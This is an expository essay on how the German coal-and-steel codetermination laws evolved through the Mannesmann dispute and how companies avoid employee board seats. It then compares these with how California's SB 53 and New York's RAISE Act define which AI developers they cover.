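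By the company's own figures, the operating contract would have saved about 35 million of the 50 million marks without ending parity. The remaining 15 million was about a tenth of one per cent of the group's external sales of 13 billion marks, though it mattered more to the tube division, which had just lost 47 million. This suggests that the management cared a good deal about leaving the 1951 Act, apart from the savings. The practical objections may still have been sincere, since a company can accept an awkward arrangement for six months but not permanently.

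A later offer, however, suggests that the management was not set on ending parity. In October The Christian Science Monitor reported that the management had proposed a compromise based on the 1956 Act, under which the parent would have kept that Act's weaker form of parity. Parliament would have had to amend the Act to fit Mannesmann, and the management may have made the offer expecting that it would not.

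### Eleven votes to ten

The dispute continued through the campaign for the Bundestag election of 5 October. In late July steelworkers walked out in support of the union. Ohashi puts their number at about 50,000, while the Monitor reports more than 30,000 and describes stoppages of one or two hours. Rudolf Judith, a member of IG Metall's executive, predicted that if Mannesmann broke out, the steel groups Thyssen, Krupp, Klöckner and Salzgitter would be next.

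The supervisory board had to approve the plan, but the employee side could not count on blocking it there. At the shareholders' meeting on 26 June, some speakers had already urged the managers to call a special meeting if the board refused, so that shareholders could overrule it with a three-quarters majority. On the union side, Judith also warned that this could happen.

The board was due to decide on 15 September. Its neutral member, Völling, proposed waiting until after the election, and the company moved the meeting to 28 November. The governing SPD-FDP coalition won, and on 24 November Chancellor Helmut Schmidt announced a bill that would keep companies under parity for six years after they stopped meeting the conditions. In Ohashi's view, this left Völling with no reason to oppose the management.

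All 21 members attended on 28 November. The ten shareholder members and Völling voted for the plan, and the ten employee members voted against it. The tube company's board approved it on 4 December, also by 11 votes to 10. Under parity, the managers had to win over the neutral member, but the employees could not veto the loss of parity.

The resolution followed the timetable that the union had rejected in August. The tube company would run the steelworks under an operating contract from 1 January to 30 June 1981 and lease them from 1 July. The interim contract kept the parent under the 1951 Act for another six months, so parliament had until the end of June to change the law.

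### The continuation laws of 1967 and 1971

Parliament had already passed two laws to slow the loss of parity. The labour minister, Herbert Ehrenberg, referred to both in a March 1981 debate (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 9/27*, 1981). He told the deputies that only 34 of the original hundred or so companies still had coal and steel codetermination, mostly because groups had merged or reorganised.

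As Eurofound explains, a group had previously stopped being covered by the co-determination rules once coal and steel had made up less than 50 per cent of its activities for more than two years. The 1967 law, nicknamed the Lex Rheinstahl, extended this period to five years.

The 1971 law made parity harder to leave. A company left only if it stopped producing coal and steel altogether, and a group only if coal and steel had fallen below 40 per cent of its turnover for at least five years, or below 25 per cent for at least two. But parliament had limited the law to the period up to 1975.

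Neither law was an obstacle to the lease. The 1967 rule was part of the 1956 Act and protected employees of parent companies covered by that Act, but Mannesmann AG was covered directly by the 1951 Act. The 1971 law had expired, and even in force, its rule for individual companies would probably not have helped, because a company that leases out its only steelworks no longer makes steel.

### The Social Democrats' bill

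The SPD's parliamentary group released a bill on 26 June 1980 that dealt with exactly this case. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherung der Montan-Mitbestimmung* (Wehner, Urbaniak and colleagues, 1980) would keep a company under the 1951 Act even if coal or steel was no longer its main business or its workforce fell to 1,000 or fewer. It would exempt companies that had ended production completely, which for a steel company meant making no pig iron, crude steel, rolled products, tubes, forgings or castings.

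A further clause denied this release to a company that no longer met the conditions because of a transaction with another company in its group. The bill's examples were mergers, leases, operating contracts, transfers of assets and the formal integration of one company into another. After such a transaction, the company would remain covered until no company in the group produced coal or steel.

Mannesmann's parent company would have stopped making steel on the day the lease began. But because it was leasing the steelworks to its own subsidiary, it would have kept its parity board for as long as any company in the group made steel or tubes. Buying more engineering firms would not have changed this.

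The clause applied regardless of motive. According to the explanatory notes, it covered internal reorganisations of any kind, because groups carry them out often and with relatively little effort. The lease would have had the same legal result whether Overbeck wanted it purely to save money or to escape the Act.

The clause did not apply to sales outside the group, so the parent could have stopped being subject to the 1951 Act at once if Mannesmann had sold the steelworks to an outside buyer. For such cases the bill allowed companies and unions to agree to continue codetermination, but it did not require them to. IG Metall already had experience with such agreements, and Judith said in July that even good ones could not permanently replace a statute.

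The most obvious objection to the bill is that it would have preserved parity even in groups that were really leaving the industry. It set no minimum share of coal and steel, so a parent that had passed its steelworks to a subsidiary would have kept its parity board even if the whole group's steel business had shrunk to one foundry. The FDP disliked any such permanent guarantee. Its spokesman Hölscher later told the Bundestag that the party had at first seen no reason to preserve parity in a company no longer defined by coal and steel.

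The SPD deputies introduced the bill on 2 July, but without the FDP they had no majority. In August some Social Democrats called for a special session to pass what The Christian Science Monitor called a "Lex Mannesmann". The nickname of the 1956 Act was therefore also applied to a proposed law against the lease. In the paper's view, the session would have achieved little beyond a quarrel within the coalition. After the election the SPD settled for Schmidt's compromise.

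### The law of 21 May 1981

The new law added the six-year continuation rule to the 1951 Act and extended the 1956 Act's existing period from five years to six. The government's draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Montan-Mitbestimmungsgesetzes und des Mitbestimmungsergänzungsgesetzes* (1981), sets the old and new wording side by side. Before the new law, employees in a parent that only owned steel companies were better protected against a sudden change than employees in a parent that ran a steelworks itself.

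Hölscher defended the six-year period as a way to stop companies from switching back and forth between two systems within a short time. The government also argued that an abrupt change could endanger cooperation and social peace. Both reasons apply equally to a company that has given up steel and one that has handed its steelworks to a subsidiary, and the rule treats the two alike.

The law gave parity stronger protection in the subsidiary than in the parent. Companies had repeatedly questioned whether making tubes counted as producing steel. This mattered for the tube company, which would soon run steelworks with 10,000 employees alongside tube mills with 30,000. The law settled the question by counting tubes, rolled products, forgings and castings as steel for every company that had a parity board on 1 July 1981. If such a company later moved the plants to an affiliate, the definition also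 applied to the affiliate, provided that this production was its main business. Ehrenberg stressed that the definition had no time limit. Parity could therefore continue indefinitely as the steelworks passed from one company to another, while the parent that had given them up kept parity for only six years.

The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, wanted to replace the 50 per cent threshold with one of 30 per cent. Ehrenberg pointed out that the 1951 Act had no turnover threshold to lower. One lignite company, for example, employed 2,000 people in mining and 1,000 in its power station. It burned all its lignite itself and so earned nothing from selling it. A turnover test would have released this company from the Act, although it was plainly in mining.

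The parties also disagreed about Mannesmann's figure. Management reported 38 per cent, while Loderer estimated that recent acquisitions had already pushed it below 30 per cent. Hölscher objected that a lower threshold would only restart the same dispute at 29 per cent.

The table compares the four rules as they would have affected Mannesmann's parent company.

| Rule | When parity ended | Effect on the parent after the lease |
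|---|---|---|
| 1967 law | Group below 50 per cent coal and steel for five years | None, because the parent was not under the 1956 Act |
| 1971 law | Company: when it stopped production. Group: below 40 per cent for five years or 25 per cent for two | None, because the law had expired in 1975 |
| SPD bill, 1980 | After a transaction within the group, when no group company made coal or steel | Parity for as long as the group made steel or tubes |
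| 1981 law | After six consecutive financial years without one of the conditions | Parity until 31 December 1987 |

### A law for winding codetermination down

The unions called the 1981 law an *Auslaufgesetz*, a law for winding down codetermination. When a Christian Democrat asked Judith about the label at a Bundestag hearing on 1 April 1981, Judith answered that it described the facts, because parity would end at Mannesmann after six years and perhaps at Salzgitter after that. Judith added that Thyssen might decide the next day to reorganise its group and start its own six-year period.

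A company could plan around a fixed period, because once it had moved its steelworks to a subsidiary, it only had to wait for the period to end. Under the SPD's bill, it would instead have had to give up steel throughout the group. The DGB rejected the draft in February because it did not secure parity for the long term. The DGB also used the government's argument about social peace against the draft, saying that employers' attempts to get rid of parity were the danger and that keeping parity was the remedy.

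The new law also reduced the unions' influence over the board. Until then, union federations had chosen the employee members from outside the company. Now they could only propose candidates. In companies under the 1951 Act, the election would be held by members of the works councils, the employees' elected bodies in the plants. The FDP presented this as a gain for democracy, and two smaller union organisations outside the DGB also favoured it. Ohashi nevertheless thinks the worst part of the law for the DGB was that it allowed parity to end.

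The SPD described the law as a safeguard. Its deputy Urbaniak argued that Mannesmann would otherwise leave parity on 1 July, and that the law would delay any change until 1987 at the earliest, giving parliament time to find something better. Norbert Blüm of the CDU called it a six-year postponement and promised the Social Democrats a memorial plaque reading "born under Konrad Adenauer, died under Helmut Schmidt". The second and third readings followed on 8 April, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 9/30* (1981), and the lease took effect as planned.

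Urbaniak was right that the law gained time, but the SPD was no longer in government when that time was running out. In autumn 1986, committee majorities recommended rejecting a bill to secure parity beyond the six years. According to a Bundestag report, the CDU/CSU and FDP opposed the bill in the economics committee, while the SPD and the Greens supported it. The following year the government proposed a short extension for companies whose periods would otherwise run out before 31 December 1988. Its title, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verlängerung von Auslaufzeiten in der Montan-Mitbestimmung*, used almost the same word as the unions, *Auslaufzeiten* (phase-out periods). Parliament adopted the extension and, before it ended, passed the 1988 law, which was meant to be permanent.

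## The limits of the German fix

At the end of 1987 only five parent companies still had parity: Mannesmann, Thyssen, Klöckner-Werke and Hoesch under the 1951 Act, and Salzgitter under the 1956 Act. Eurofound explains that parliament used the 1988 law to lower the threshold in the 1956 Act and so protect the parity that remained. A parent without steelworks of its own now kept parity if its coal and steel subsidiaries either produced at least 20 per cent of the group's value added, down from half in the original Act, or employed more than 2,000 people, however large the rest of the group was.

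Latzel (2010), in *Gleichheit in der Unternehmensmitbestimmung*, a legal dissertation that argues against special rules for coal and steel, writes that only one company would still have had parity in 1989 without this law. Latzel must mean parent companies, because about thirty coal and steel producers were themselves covered by the 1951 Act. Latzel calls the 1956 Act "lex Mannesmann I" and the 1981 law "lex Mannesmann II", but doesn't number the 1988 law, though it was again Mannesmann's case that brought it before the courts.

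### Measuring a fifth of the group

Value added here means turnover minus the cost of materials and services bought from outside. A steelworks buys a lot of ore, coke and scrap, so its share of a group's value added can be much smaller than its share of sales. Take a group with sales of 1,000 million marks:

| Million marks | Turnover | Bought-in materials and services | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
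| Steel subsidiaries | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Other subsidiaries | 700 | 250 | 450 |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |

Steel accounts for 30 per cent of the group's turnover but only 18 per cent of its value added (100 out of 550), so the group fails the test. The deduction can also raise steel's share, as the example from the 1950s showed.

Small changes can decide the result. If ore became cheaper and the steel subsidiaries' purchases fell from 200 to 187 million, with sales unchanged, their share would rise just above 20 per cent. The six-year rule absorbs swings like this but does less against lasting changes. If the steel subsidiaries bought in only 180 million, their share would be 21 per cent. If they then dismissed their maintenance crews and paid an outside contractor 20 million for the same work, their share would fall to 18 per cent, although they would produce as much steel as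 before.

The Act counts a flat one fifth of turnover that does not come from goods the group has made or processed itself, with no deduction. On this wording, a telephone business with sales of 500 million counts as 100 million, whatever it spends. The rule saves a good deal of accounting, but it makes the result depend less on what each business contributes.

Critics complained in the 1950s that the group itself would supply the figures. The Act has the parent company's existing auditor calculate the ratio, with no public authority involved. Under the 2006 version published by juris, the auditor must do this every financial year and report in writing within five months of the year's end. The auditor can demand information from every company in the group, and a supervisory board that doubts the findings can have them checked again. The management must pass the result to the works councils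 and the union federations, so employees learn each year how close the group is to the threshold.

### The court's objection to the headcount

In January 1989 Mannesmann announced that it would fill its supervisory board under the 1988 law. As in 1953, an investors' association went to court. This time it was the *Deutsche Schutzvereinigung für Wertpapierbesitz*, which argued that the new law was unconstitutional and that the 1976 Act should apply instead. In 1991 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which took eight years to answer.

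During those years Mannesmann moved away from steel. According to Eurofound, the tube business produced 20 per cent of the group's value added in 1991 and less than that in every later year. In 1997 Mannesmann put its remaining tube production into a joint venture with the French company Vallourec. By then the group built machinery, made car parts and sold telecommunications services, and had about 131,000 employees. The management told the court that only 120 of them worked in iron and steel, and the board member Klaus Esser said this work produced less than one per cent of value added.

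The figure of 120 is not directly comparable with the law's 2,000. Management counted people in iron and steel, while the law's headcount test covered everyone who worked for a subsidiary covered by the 1951 Act, including accountants and drivers. But even the law's 2,000 people were only 1.5 per cent of Mannesmann's workforce.

The federal government, four of the states and the unions defended the law. Walter Riester, the labour minister, argued that steel could shrink in an orderly way only if employers and employees cooperated. Ursula Engelen-Kefer of the DGB said that parity had helped avoid redundancies. These arguments support codetermination in a steel company, but they give less support to parity at the head of a group that had mostly left steel, unless the parent was still deciding what happened to the remaining steelworkers.

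The Federal Constitutional Court gave its judgment on 2 March 1999 (Mannesmann, 1 BvL 2/91, BVerfGE 99, 367). According to Eurofound, it struck down the headcount test because the test violated the principle of equality in Article 3 of the constitution. If the law treats some parent companies differently because of coal and steel, it needs a criterion that shows coal and steel matter in the group, and a fixed number of employees does not show that. In a group of 5,000 people, 2,000 steelworkers probably dominate the business, but in a group of 131,000 the managers may hardly notice them.

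However, the fixed number helped the unions because it was harder to avoid. A group can leave parity under a percentage test by buying other companies, since each purchase makes steel a smaller part of the whole. The headcount test ignored steel's share of the group, so a group could leave only by cutting its coal and steel subsidiaries down to 2,000 people. Ignoring that share also made the test unconstitutional.

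The court accepted the rest of the law, including the six-year period and the rule that a group already under parity stays under it at 20 per cent steel, while a newcomer needs more than half. Two groups with the same business can therefore have different boards. A group that has fallen from 60 per cent steel to 30 keeps parity, while one that has grown from 10 per cent to 30 does not get it.

If 1992 was the first year below a fifth, the sixth was 1997, so by 1999 only the headcount test could keep Mannesmann under the old rules. Without that test, the company came under the 1976 Act. The board election of May 1999 still followed the old rules because the Düsseldorf court had not yet applied the ruling. Parity had lasted almost eighteen years after the lease of the steelworks, three times as long as the 1981 law had provided for.

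Employers welcomed the judgment, although their own confederation expected it to affect only two companies. Rieble, a Munich labour lawyer, points out in the critical essay *Mitbestimmung zwischen Legitimationslast und Modernisierungsdruck* that the court examined only how parliament had preserved existing parity, not parity in coal and steel as such. Latzel notes that when the court upheld the 1976 Act in 1979, it relied on the shareholders' slight advantage and final say, which parity removes. A law that extended parity to many more corporate groups might therefore face a constitutional objection that the Mannesmann judgment did not address.

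### One fifth of the employees

The DGB and IG Metall called for a new law, and parliament replaced the fixed number with a proportion. It probably did so in one of the two amendments mentioned in the Act's transitional provisions, dated 23 July 2001 and 18 May 2004. In the 2006 text, a parent that fails the value-added test still qualifies if its coal and steel subsidiaries normally employ more than a fifth of the group's staff. At Mannesmann that would have meant more than 26,200 people. If a group meets this headcount test, the auditor need not calculate value added. Latzel, otherwise a severe critic of these laws, accepts that the headcount test is now constitutional.

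There have been few companies to apply the new test to. Latzel writes that no company has come under the 1956 Act since 1999. The five parent companies of 1987 had left parity or were about to. Hoesch merged with Krupp in 1992, and the combined group came under the 1976 Act, with some additional agreements. Thyssen merged with Krupp-Hoesch a few years later on similar terms. Klöckner-Werke stopped making steel in 1994, and its period was due to run out on 30 September 2001. Mannesmann left because of the ruling.

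That left Salzgitter, which Eurofound expected to be the only group with parity at the top from October 2001. This appears to conflict with Latzel, but both may be right. Salzgitter AG was the steelmaker Preussag Stahl until 1998, so the 1951 Act may have covered it through its own steelworks, without the 1956 Act.

In March 1998, IG Metall, the works councils and the two companies negotiated a substitute for parity in the Thyssen merger. They agreed that the 1976 Act would apply, but added a small committee of the board's chair, one shareholder representative and one employee representative. If the two sides of the board disagree, the committee looks for a solution both can accept. It also prepares a joint proposal for the labour director. Such agreements became common. A 2005 survey cited by Latzel found 45 companies with coal and steel codetermination, about half of them only through voluntary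 agreements. Some lawyers doubt that these agreements are binding, so employees may have the same problem as at Mannesmann in 1953, when a shareholder objected.

The entry rule also leaves a gap for new holding companies, which were the original problem. As worded in 2006, the Act covers a parent company that has never had parity only after its coal and steel subsidiaries have produced more than half of the group's value added for six financial years in a row. The only exception is for a company that was previously under the 1951 Act itself. If someone founded a holding company today and put it on top of a steelworks, as Mannesmann's owners did in 1952, the holding would apparently have no parity for its first six years, even if the group made nothing but steel. A court might count the years before the holding existed, but the text does not provide for that.

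Even in a parent with full parity, the employee members of the supervisory board do not get a vote on everything. When the parent holds at least a quarter of another company, its management must follow the supervisory board's decision on how to vote those shares on dissolving that company, transferring its assets or appointing its supervisory board. That decision needs only a majority of the shareholder members. The provision made a clause from Mannesmann AG's founding contract into law; the clause was meant to stop codetermination from building up at each lower level of the group. Owners can therefore use the parent's votes to move assets out of a subsidiary even if every employee member of the parent's board objects. The employees' remaining protection is the subsidiary's own board, if it is codetermined.

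### Staying below the threshold

Most German employees never worked under the coal and steel laws. Their seats on supervisory boards depend on the one-third law and the 1976 Act, which have thresholds of 500 and 2,000 employees. Companies can avoid both laws in ways unrelated to what they produce.

One gap is the one-third law's narrow attribution rule, which does not count a subsidiary's staff towards the parent's total just because the parent owns a majority of the shares. A parent with 150 employees and four majority-owned subsidiaries with 450 each would form a group of 1,950 people, but none of the five companies would have to give employees a board seat, because none has more than 500. If the parent signed control contracts with its subsidiaries, all 1,950 employees would count towards its total, and it would have to give them a third of its board seats. If the group instead hired another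 51 people, the broader rule in the 1976 Act would count all 2,001, and the employees' share of the parent's board seats would have to rise from none to half.

Latzel points out that a parent loses little by avoiding the contract, because it can usually direct a subsidiary through its majority holding anyway. Parliament left the gap deliberately. It wrote the rule in the 1960s, when a broader one could not win a majority, kept it unchanged in 1976 and carried it over into the new one-third law in 2004. As an odd side effect, if the parent has more than 500 employees of its own, its subsidiaries' staff may vote for its supervisory board, although they are not counted in determining whether the board must have employee members.

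Latzel considers this unequal treatment unconstitutional, arguing that if the authorities can work out who belongs to the group for the vote, they can do so for the count. The company lawyer Mathias Habersack disagrees. He argues that tying attribution to a contract is not arbitrary, because only the contract gives the parent a legal right to issue orders. His argument is legally respectable, but it fits poorly with the original reason for group codetermination, since employees wanted seats in the parent because of the decisions it actually made.

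Companies can also avoid codetermination through their choice of legal form. The German laws apply only to the types of company they list, all of which are German. Rieble described how a company with a foreign legal form could have its head office and staff in Germany without codetermination. Partnerships are also exempt in principle. The 1976 Act partly makes up for this by counting a limited partnership's employees as those of the company that runs it, but the one-third law has no such rule.

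A third route uses the European Company (*Societas Europaea*, or SE), a type of stock corporation created by EU law. In an SE, management and employees negotiate over the seats on the board, starting from the rights employees already have. Similar to the continuation rule in the coal and steel laws, which keeps parity in place after a company has changed, this protects employees whose company already has a codetermined board when it converts. But it also lets a company that converts early avoid parity as it grows. A German stock corporation with 1,900 employees has to give them a third of the seats. If it becomes an SE and then grows to 5,000 employees, it can generally keep the one-third board. Without the conversion, it would have had to give employees half the seats once it had more than 2,000 of them.

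Germany has more than 400 of the just over 700 SEs in Europe, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), the research foundation of the DGB unions. A summary of the same research in the foundation's newsletter, Böckler Impuls (2024), reports that 107 German SEs had more than 2,000 employees in Germany in 2020, and that 80 per cent of these had no board with half its seats for employees. By 2022 the number had risen to 122 and the proportion to 84 per cent.

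### New business in a sister company

By contrast, an SE whose employees held half the board seats before it converted keeps that arrangement. Lawyers have looked for ways around this too, and a handout from an April 2024 conference of ZAAR (2024), a labour law centre in Munich, describes several. The SE can turn back into a German stock corporation, but this helps only if it also moves enough employees elsewhere, for instance into separate operating companies, to fall below the German threshold. It can also merge in stages with a company that has no codetermination, a method the handout names after the gases group Linde.

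The handout suggests what it calls a revolving company structure. The owners set up a sister company as an SE with only a few employees and agree with those employees that its board will have no employee seats. All new business goes to the sister company. The old company continues its existing business until that runs out, and ends up as a shell or a property owner. Its shareholders have to approve the change in its purpose, but it doesn't transfer any factories.

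This arrangement gets around the SE rules, and it would also have escaped the Social Democrats' bill of 1980. That bill would have kept a company under parity after a merger, lease or transfer of assets within its group, but here the group transfers nothing, because the new activity starts in the new company. Only a rule that counted both sister companies together, or that depended on why the owners had set up the second one, could cover the arrangement. An AI developer could do the same by leaving its current model where it is and training the next one in a new affiliate.

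German law on European Companies (SEs) contains a purpose test of sorts, since it forbids using an SE to take participation rights away from employees or to withhold them. According to the handout, the sister company is not a misuse. This view has some merit, because the old company's employees keep their seats for as long as they work there, and the people the sister company hires never had any to lose. But ten years later, the group may be running much the same kind of business with no employees on any board. Whether that counts as withholding rights depends on whether one looks at individual employees or at the business as a whole, and a general ban on misuse does not settle that.

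The EU's Court of Justice ruled on European Companies (SEs) in 2024. Hay, who directs the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's codetermination institute, read the ruling as an implicit hint to lawmakers. In *Böckler Impuls*, Hay urged the next federal government to correct the "enormous weaknesses" in the SE legislation and make employees' rights independent of a company's legal form.

### How many companies have no codetermined board

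The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) also provides the best figures on all these routes together. It identified 1,084 companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany at the end of 2022, excluding those legally exempt because of their political, religious or journalistic aims. Of these, 656 had a supervisory board with half its seats for employees, mostly of the 1976 type. Another 256, with more than 1.7 million employees, had lawfully avoided one. The remaining 172, with over 720,000 employees, were legally required to have such a board but did not have one.

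The share of large companies that complied with the law fell from about 67 per cent in 2019 to about 60 per cent in 2022. According to the foundation's newsletter Böckler Impuls (2024), the share that lawfully avoided it rose from 20.5 to 23.6 per cent over the same period, while the share that unlawfully ignored it grew faster, from 12 to 15.9 per cent. Better attribution rules would not help with companies that already fall under the law and ignore it.

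For companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, the figures are less certain, but the gaps look larger. Sick (2024), in *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung*, the source of these counts, estimates that up to 1,500 more companies would come under the one-third law if parliament closed the attribution gap. More than 800 others already come under it but do not apply it.

The foundation campaigns for codetermination and calls the lawful cases "tricks", but its method can be checked. A team under the law professor Walter Bayer searched company databases, annual accounts and the commercial register. The researchers think the true numbers are higher because they missed some cases. The main difficulty is interpreting the 256 companies. The foundation itself says that some avoided codetermination deliberately and others as a side effect. A family firm, for example, may have been a partnership for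 generations. So although the count measures how many employees the law fails to reach, it doesn't show how many owners were trying to escape it.

### Lawful choices

Employers and their advisers reply that these companies have done nothing wrong. Parliament wrote laws with thresholds and lists of legal forms, EU law offers the SE to everyone, and a company may choose among the forms available. According to ZAAR's summary of the Munich conference, Rieble described the spread of the SE as voting with one's feet. On this view, avoidance is evidence about the law. If five out of six large SEs have avoided giving employees half the board seats, perhaps few owners would accept the rule if they had a choice.

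That is probably true, but it proves little, because owners would also choose to avoid many other rules that protect other people, and the employees have no comparable vote. A stronger argument in Rieble's essay is about who takes part. German law gives seats to employees in Germany and generally leaves out those abroad. If only a fifth of a group's staff work in Germany, Rieble asks what right that fifth has to help direct decisions that affect everyone. As Rieble acknowledges, this objection would justify giving foreign employees a vote as much as it would justify abolishing the seats.

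Rieble also uses the ease of avoidance to defend the law's constitutionality. The easier it is for owners to avoid codetermination, the less the law restricts their freedom to run a business. A law that blocked every way of avoiding codetermination would therefore need a stronger justification than the present law does, though Rieble does not press this point.

Reform has moved slowly. A coalition agreement, probably that of 2021, promised to extend group attribution to the one-third law and to tighten the rules for SEs. In June 2024 a lobbying foundation for family businesses registered its opposition to both plans in the Bundestag's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Unternehmerische Mitbestimmung nicht verschärfen*, 2024). The entry was still current in June 2026, so the foundation evidently still considered the matter open.

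Another legal form may soon be available. According to the news compilation *German, Codetermination*, the European Commission presented a draft in spring 2026 for an "EU Inc.", a company that founders could register online within 48 hours and without minimum capital. Trade unions and the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung warn that businesses could use it to get around national codetermination laws.

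## Which companies frontier AI laws cover

Frontier AI laws and the German codetermination laws use different tests for which companies they cover. California and New York regulate the company that trained a large model, while the European Union regulates the company that puts one on the European market. In the two American states, the number of duties a developer has depends partly on the revenue of its whole corporate group, but only the developer has to carry them out. As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it and had passed none of them.

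### Training as the trigger in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

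The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person (in law, this includes a company) who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.

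Because the law counts the computing power a company intends to use, it covers the company from the start of a large training run rather than months later, when the run passes the threshold. A start-up that begins a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer on the first day, when it has used almost none of them. From then on it is barred, for instance, from punishing a member of its safety team for warning the state's Attorney General about a serious danger.

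The definition also has no end date. A company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and has since left the AI business is still a frontier developer, because it "has trained" one. Mannesmann's parent company, by contrast, could get out of the 1951 Act by giving up its steelworks.

A company that has only bought a frontier model, stored its weights or sold access to it is not a frontier developer. Neither is a parent company that only owns the developer. The 1951 Act had the same gap for parent companies.

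The count towards 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a first version and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the improved version is a frontier model. If different companies carry out the two stages, neither has used 10^26 operations itself, and it is unclear from the wording whether either is a frontier developer.

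### Revenue across the group

SB 53 imposes more duties on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether the control is direct or runs through other companies.

This broad attribution rule counts a corporate group's revenue toward the developer's threshold. A laboratory that earns $40 million a year from its model and belongs to a retail group with revenues of $20 billion would count as a large frontier developer, even though nearly all the group's revenue comes from groceries. If the group sold the laboratory to its founders, the laboratory would become an ordinary frontier developer in the first calendar year after a full year of independence, assuming its own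 revenue stayed below the threshold.

The rule combines only affiliates' revenue. The definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates, so the text does not require adding one affiliate's computing power to another's. The rule also does not extend the developer's duties to its parent. In the example, the laboratory must publish the safety documents, but the retail parent that can replace its managers has no duties under the Act. Germany's 1976 Act goes further, because its attribution rule places the duty on the parent itself.

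SB 53 does not define control, and many AI laboratories have large minority investors. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 per cent of a laboratory, chooses two of its seven directors and supplies all its chips. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the two are affiliates. The answer would matter only if the laboratory's own revenue was below $500 million, and the largest developers' own revenues are far above that.

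A more obvious gap is that the large category can exclude laboratories with rich investors but no product. Because investment does not count as revenue, a company could raise several billion dollars and train one of the most capable models in the world without entering the category.

### Duties and penalties under SB 53

The main duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. This document describes how the company tests whether its models could cause a catastrophe, responds to the results, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A company that doesn't follow its framework violates the law, although the law does not set a safety standard that the framework must meet.

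| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on releasing a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Internal use | No regular report | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
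| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No further duty |
| Public statements | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |
| Employees who report dangers | No retaliation, and clear notice of their rights | An anonymous channel inside the company |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

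The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer published soon after Newsom signed the law, lists the risk summaries as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only from large ones.

As the last row shows, the Attorney General can seek the Act's civil penalties only from a large frontier developer. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the Act provides no fine for it. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them. A company whose revenue drops below $500 million therefore has fewer duties under the Act and no longer faces civil penalties for neglecting the rest.

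The Act requires a release report only if a company deploys a model, meaning that it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other programs. Making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company that keeps a model for its own engineers therefore does not need a release report. The Act does not specify whether an affiliate counts as a third party.

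### How the threshold rose

When SB 53 reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, it applied equally to everyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for the hearing on 16 July, explains that the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening small start-ups.

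By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The final law added duties for some smaller developers. A developer earning $80 million would have fallen outside the July amendment's definition of a large developer, the bill's only category at the time, but the final law gives it the lighter set of duties. Companies between the two revenue thresholds benefited most. A developer earning $300 million would have had to publish a full safety protocol under the July version, but now owes only the basic release report, incident reports and the other duties that apply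 to all developers the law covers.

The legislature also changed who could adjust the definition. The July bill allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 2027 and then every year. The Attorney General could not extend the definition to less wealthy developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law. In the final version, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

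The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These are sensible criteria, but the department cannot act on its own findings. If developers restructure their companies to avoid a definition, California will need a statute to amend it. West Germany needed a similar statute after 1951, and the Bundestag took five years to pass one.

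### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test from California's to determine which companies it covers, but its final test is close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after she and lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

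The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), measured size by spending on computing. A model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its final training run cost more than $100 million at market prices. A large developer was a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The text also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

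Under the original Act, if a developer transferred the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties. A seller that kept even a licence would presumably have remained responsible.

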